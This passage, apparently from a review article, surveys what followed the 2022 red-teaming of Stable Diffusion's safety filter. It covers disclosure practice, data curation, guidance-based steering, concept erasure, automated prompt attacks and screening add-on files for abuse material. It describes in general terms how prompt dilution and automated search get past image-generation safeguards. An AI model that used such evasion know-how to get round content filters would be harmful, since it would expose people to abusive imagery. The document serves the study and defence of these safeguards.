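Besides calling for open documentation, Rando and colleagues made several recommendations based on practice in computer security. (They also favoured removing unwanted images from the training data.)

"Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter" recommends that developers publish a comprehensive analysis of a safeguard's limitations and keep it up to date, much as security researchers record software flaws under standard numbers in CVE, a public catalogue. A company choosing a filter could then look up its known failures. The analogy is imperfect because a software maker can usually repair a flaw soon after its publication, whereas prompt dilution follows from how CLIP represents a whole image, and no small patch removes it. A catalogue entry would therefore help evaders for as long as anyone ran the filter, but it would also give those running it a reason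 to add another check.

Teams that release popular models should have a formal security policy and a named contact for responsible disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately before making it public.

*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* also advises developers to release models in stages, so that a smaller group can find problems first. Stability AI had nominally done this by giving researchers the model 12 days before the public. But the filter arrived only in the last three days, so researchers had no filter to test for most of that time. Staging is also harder to enforce when testers receive the model itself, as the leaked copies showed. If testers find a serious flaw, a company can withdraw access to a model on its own servers but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

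### What developers have published since

The filter did get its own model card. The history of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* (2022) dates it to 25 November 2022, about seven weeks after the paper appeared, and lists no later change. The card identifies the version of CLIP, which the researchers had needed to find in unmerged code, but it is otherwise largely an unfilled template. The phrase "More information needed" occurs 27 times in CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*. Some of the blanks are harmless, since a filter that nobody trained has no training data to describe. But the fields for test results and for a contact are also blank, and these correspond directly to requests in the paper.

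The card has no list of concepts and does not mention violence. Its section on risks consists of general remarks about language models and passages copied from CLIP's documentation. The card also warns users not to run the filter with the transformers software library, but its sample code loads the filter from that library.

Stability AI now publishes more about its general approach. On its *Stable Safety* page, the company says it filters its training data and screens both prompts and outputs in the services it hosts. It has an annual transparency report, an address for reporting misuse and a form for users to appeal a warning or suspension. It also argues that open models let researchers and authorities "look under the hood". The page does not give the output filter's categories, thresholds or error rates, so another company would still have to consult other documents or run its own tests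 to learn what the filter misses. The reporting address is for misuse, whereas Rando and colleagues recommended a contact for disclosing flaws in the safeguard itself.

Stability AI also uses a hidden list that is much easier to defend. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works against child sexual abuse material, supplies hashes of known criminal images, which companies use to stop the images from spreading. Nobody could publish the originals, and an attacker can't recover a photograph by trying words from a dictionary, as one can with a short phrase. Users can still learn exactly what kind of material the list covers, which Stable Diffusion's users could not do for its filter's list in 2022.

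Some AI products have formal channels for reporting flaws. GitHub's bug bounty, which invites outsiders to report security flaws, includes Copilot. For Copilot's coding agent, GitHub asks for evidence that the agent reached something outside its assigned repository, which gives researchers a clear test of what counts as a flaw. An image filter has no such boundary, because every classifier misses some images and one more miss proves little. To run a similar programme for a filter, a developer would first have to publish what the filter is supposed to block and how often it is expected to fail.

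## Alternatives to filtering finished images, and how they were red-teamed

Rando and colleagues wrote that developers can address safety more easily while designing a model than by patching it afterwards, and that removing sensitive content from the training data is "likely much more effective" than any output filter. They offered no experiment to support this. Other researchers have since tested training-data curation, steering the model during generation, and erasing concepts from its weights.

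One argument against filters is that home users can switch off an open model's filter, so it is most useful on hosted services, and only if they leave it on. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues tried the image generator on the website Lexica and got images that the filter would have withheld, apparently without any restriction.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 after removing sexual images from the training data. The release came about seven weeks after the paper, but there is no sign that the paper prompted it. Emad Mostaque, the company's head, gave child protection as the reason. A model that has learned to draw both children and sexual content may combine them, even if its training data contained no images of abuse. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," Mostaque wrote, according to The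 Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. (NSFW, "not safe for work", usually means sexual content.)

Some users accused the company of censorship. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions, and one of its moderators argued that nobody restricts what an artist can draw with a brush. Mostaque answered that users could train sexual content back into the model, and that no critic had explained why a public model should include both kinds of image. Some of the anger was about prompts naming particular artists or celebrities, which no longer worked well. Mostaque attributed this to a new text encoder rather than to the removal of their pictures, as Meyer (2022) also reported in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*.

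Mostaque's first answer weakens the safety case for curation. If users can add the content back, curation in an open model makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it. Curation is still harder to undo than a filter, because users need data and computing power to retrain a model but not to skip a filter.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 also still produced more nudity than the protests suggested. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues tested it on I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues had collected from Lexica. The prompts cover seven categories, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. Only 1.5% of them contain toxic language, so a check for bad words would miss nearly all of them. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in 417 from version 2.0,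 a fall of 48%. Training on the filtered data had taken 150,000 GPU-hours.

A post-hoc filter that caught 48% of those images would have had the same effect. Stable Diffusion's own filter caught 52% of the unsafe images in the Unsafe Diffusion dataset. The two tests used different images and different definitions of "unsafe", so they can't show which method is better, but they don't support the claim "much more effective".

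*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) reports a smaller improvement in an appendix. On the sexual prompts in I2P, the share of inappropriate images fell from 35% to 29%. Over all seven categories it rose from 39% to 40%, and for violence from 43% to 44%. The measure included Q16, which flags many harmless images and so may have hidden some of the gain. But the flat result for violence was to be expected, since Stability AI had removed only sexual content. Curation had the same gap as the safety filter because in both cases somebody had to decide what counted as unsafe.

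### Controlled tests of training-data curation

Stable Diffusion 2.0 had a new text encoder as well as new training data, so nobody can attribute the changes to curation alone. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of curation more directly by training the same model several times and changing only the images. The classifier LlavaGuard had flagged 1.2% of their 7.9 million training images as unsafe. They removed those images for one version and added extra copies of them for others. Each version then generated images from 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts meant to produce unsafe content.

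| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Adversarial prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Removing every flagged image from the original collection reduced unsafe outputs by about a fifth, so curation works but leaves most of the problem. It did not measurably reduce image quality, although some users had blamed curation for poorer pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0. People who entered harmless prompts would not have noticed a difference in safety.

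The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe when the collection held about eight million images, and 26.2% were unsafe when it held one million.

A model trained on images that LlavaGuard had classed as safe still produced unsafe ones. LlavaGuard might have missed some unsafe training images, so the researchers also removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged, one of which was Stable Diffusion's old safety filter. Unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%. Most of the training images were AI-generated, so the researchers also tried real photographs from the web, and the figure rose to 23.1%. By ruling out other explanations, they concluded that the model probably assembles unsafe scenes from individually harmless parts, but they did not observe this directly.

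Replacing the text encoder with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to suppress unsafe meanings, lowered the share of unsafe outputs to 9.6%. But when Friedrich and colleagues trained the cleanest model further on attractive, harmless pictures, its share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, almost as high as the most contaminated model's before such training. A company that curates its data therefore needs to retest the model after every later stage of training.

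Curation affected nudity and sexual content most. It had little effect on hate or self-harm, which depend more on context. Friedrich and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The overall share of unsafe outputs rose by about six percentage points a year, but nudity stayed flat. They suggest that developers were filtering their data for sexual content and little else.

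The child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend that developers keep pictures of children out of any training data that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether this would work in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. To avoid producing anything illegal, they used "a child wearing glasses" as a stand-in for the combination of children and sexual content.

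The researchers first compared more than 20 ways of finding children in image collections. The best found 94% of the pictures of children but also flagged 35% of the pictures without them. In a collection of billions of images, the missed 6% would amount to millions of pictures. The researchers then trained models with and without the filtered images and asked people to judge the results. Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, and the children in the pictures looked at least six years older. Even so, a user needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success, which implies that more than one attempt in five worked. Further training removed most of the remaining difficulty.

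The second stand-in, the Pokémon character Sprigatito, tested perfect filtering, since it appeared only after Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the model could not have seen it. No prompt produced the character, but after further training, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses, as requested. Creţu and colleagues concluded that filtering children out of training data gives limited protection in closed models and none in open ones. Their models were much smaller than commercial ones, but they expect filtering to be less effective on larger training sets because more pictures would slip through.

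The paper's claim holds up only in part. Curation reduces unsafe output and nobody can simply switch it off, but on its own it has not proved "much more effective" than a filter. Its advantage is greatest in closed models, which users can't retrain, but filters also work best there.

### Steering a model away from unwanted content

Safe Latent Diffusion leaves both the training data and the model's weights alone and changes how the model generates each picture. At every step, an ordinary diffusion model predicts the noise in the unfinished image twice, once with the user's prompt and once without any prompt. It then exaggerates the difference, which pulls the picture towards the prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third prediction, based on a text that lists unwanted content. Write *e(0)* for the prediction without a prompt, *e(p)* for the one with the user's prompt and *e(u)* for the one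 with the unwanted text. The model then uses

*e(0) + g × [e(p) − e(0) − m × (e(u) − e(0))]*,

where *g* sets the strength of the prompt and *m* the strength of the push away from unwanted content. The method sets *m* to zero in those parts of the prediction where the prompt isn't leading towards such content, so harmless pictures should change little.

The unwanted text is a plain list that developers can edit, not a hidden one, and it includes hate, violence, nudity, drug use and theft. Schramowski and colleagues worried, as Rando and colleagues had, that others could use the technique for censorship, and urged developers to state what they suppress.

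On I2P, the strongest setting reduced the share of inappropriate images from 39% to 9%. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers attribute most of the 9% to false alarms by their classifiers. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, steering cut the share from 40% to 10% overall, and from 29% to 5% on the sexual prompts.

The researchers nevertheless disagreed with removing all inappropriate content from training data. Their method relies on what a model has learned about such content to steer away from it, so they feared that complete removal would weaken the method. Their results for Stable Diffusion 2.0 show little sign of this, though its text encoder had still been trained on unfiltered data. For sensitive uses, such as products for children, they recommended running the safety filter as well.

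Steering has the same weakness as a filter, because it is an extra step during generation that anyone who runs the model can leave out.

### Erasing concepts from the weights

Gandikota and colleagues wanted a safeguard that would stay in the model when people downloaded it. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion, keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and retrains a second copy to move away from one named concept. With *e(c)* for the teacher's prediction when the prompt is the concept, the second copy learns to predict

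*e(0) − n × [e(c) − e(0)]*,

where *n* sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose that for one value in the image the teacher predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the concept. With *n* = 1, the retrained copy should predict 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Asking for the concept now pushes the picture in the opposite direction.

The training takes 1,000 small steps and needs no images, only the name of the concept. To remove an artist's style, the researchers changed the weights that process the prompt, which left other styles nearly intact. To remove nudity, they changed the remaining weights, because a model can produce nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

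They wrote, too optimistically, that users could not circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) compares erasure methods on I2P and reports that Erased Stable Diffusion still produced a small number of explicit images, while some rival methods produced many. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) call erasure the main technique for making open models safer, but cite numerous studies that found weaknesses in it. The model-sharing site CivitAI uses a form of erasure in its online image generator, which is a sensible place for it because users can't retrain the model there.

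### From hand-written prompts to automated search

Rando and colleagues wrote their test prompts by hand. Within about a year, other researchers had automated the search for prompts that defeat safeguards. *Prompting4Debugging* (2023) reported that around half of the prompts that had seemed safe in existing test sets could be modified to defeat safeguards, including steering and erasure. *Ring-A-Bell* (2023) found that models could often still produce concepts that were supposed to have been erased. *FLIRT* (2023) found more failures in Stable Diffusion than earlier automated methods did, even in versions with added safeguards.

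These results limit what we can conclude from the earlier ones. A low score on a fixed prompt set such as I2P shows how a model responds to prompts that people wrote without that safeguard in mind, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model responds to someone who keeps trying to get around the safeguard.

Shared benchmarks later let researchers compare safeguards on the same terms. JailbreakDiffBench (2025) compares attacks on image generators and defences against them, while T2ISafety also covers fairness and bias. Researchers also reuse older prompt sets such as I2P, from which Leng and colleagues took 220 prompts to study newer image generators. They switched off all external safeguards to measure the models alone. On one set of long, descriptive prompts, an average of 28% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were unsafe, compared with 61% from Janus Pro, a model that combines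 language and image generation.

The older design seemed safe partly because it couldn't carry out some prompts, and a benchmark that counts only unsafe images treats those failures as safe results. In a separate test with complicated prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled images for 80% of the unsafe prompts and 75.5% of harmless versions of them. It produced no unsafe images when given unsafe prompts in Chinese, because it couldn't understand them.

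### What later researchers took from the paper

*Ring-A-Bell* makes the clearest direct use of the 2022 paper, citing prompt dilution as an example of how people get around safeguards. The 2022 paper gave later researchers a simple, named case of a safeguard that failed under ordinary-looking prompts.

The paper's influence on automated red teaming is harder to establish, because two other developments would have led to similar work on images without it. Researchers had automated the red teaming of language models by early 2022, and the public release of Stable Diffusion gave everyone an image model to test.

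The safety filter itself became a standard baseline, mainly because it is free and came with a very popular model. Schramowski and colleagues recorded its results for every prompt in I2P. Friedrich and colleagues, who cite the filter's download page, still used it to evaluate images in 2026.

Many other citations are brief. *RealEra* (2024), an erasure method paper, cites Rando and colleagues as the source for "post-generation content filtering", although they criticised such a filter rather than building one. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite them for the point that users can easily remove filters from open models, but Rando and colleagues' own experiments tested ways to get past a filter that was still running. Recent work still cites their paper, including *Keep It CALM* and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, from October and November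 2026.

Opinion on data curation has shifted since Rando and colleagues contrasted it with patches. *HOSE* (2026), a paper on another erasure method, describes both data cleaning and the safety filter as "surface-level patches rather than structural solutions". That judgement is understandable given the experiments on curation, but erasure has not been shown to deserve a better one.

### Assessing models without generating images

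Rando and colleagues suspected that prompt dilution would also weaken the filter's stricter rule for images of children. They could not have checked this fully, because generating child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States and elsewhere, even for research. Websites that host models face the same obstacle. Users upload many small add-on files, called LoRAs, that specialise a model in a particular subject, and offenders have made some for generating child sexual abuse material. Reports of AI-generated abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house, rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024.

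In April 2026, Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, proposed a way to screen these add-on files without producing any images. They attach each add-on to its base model, feed in random noise and record the network's internal activity. They then train a simple classifier on this activity to distinguish harmful add-ons from harmless ones. The researchers did not possess or train any abuse-related add-ons, and authorised organisations kept all such material.

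The method identified every abuse-related add-on in the test: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for its successor SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev, a newer model. These samples are small, and a perfect score on 18 files is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 85%. The method wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary add-ons for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.2% for FLUX.1-dev. CivitAI reports hundreds of thousands of new add-ons in a single month. A 1% error rate would produce 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 harmless files, so people would still have to review the results.

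The method can detect whether somebody trained an add-on directly on abuse material, but not yet whether an ordinary base model could produce such material or whether two harmless add-ons could do so together. It also doesn't test image filters, so the suspicion about the rule for children remains untested. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask anyone who finds a way around their method to report it privately first, as Rando and colleagues had recommended for safety filters.
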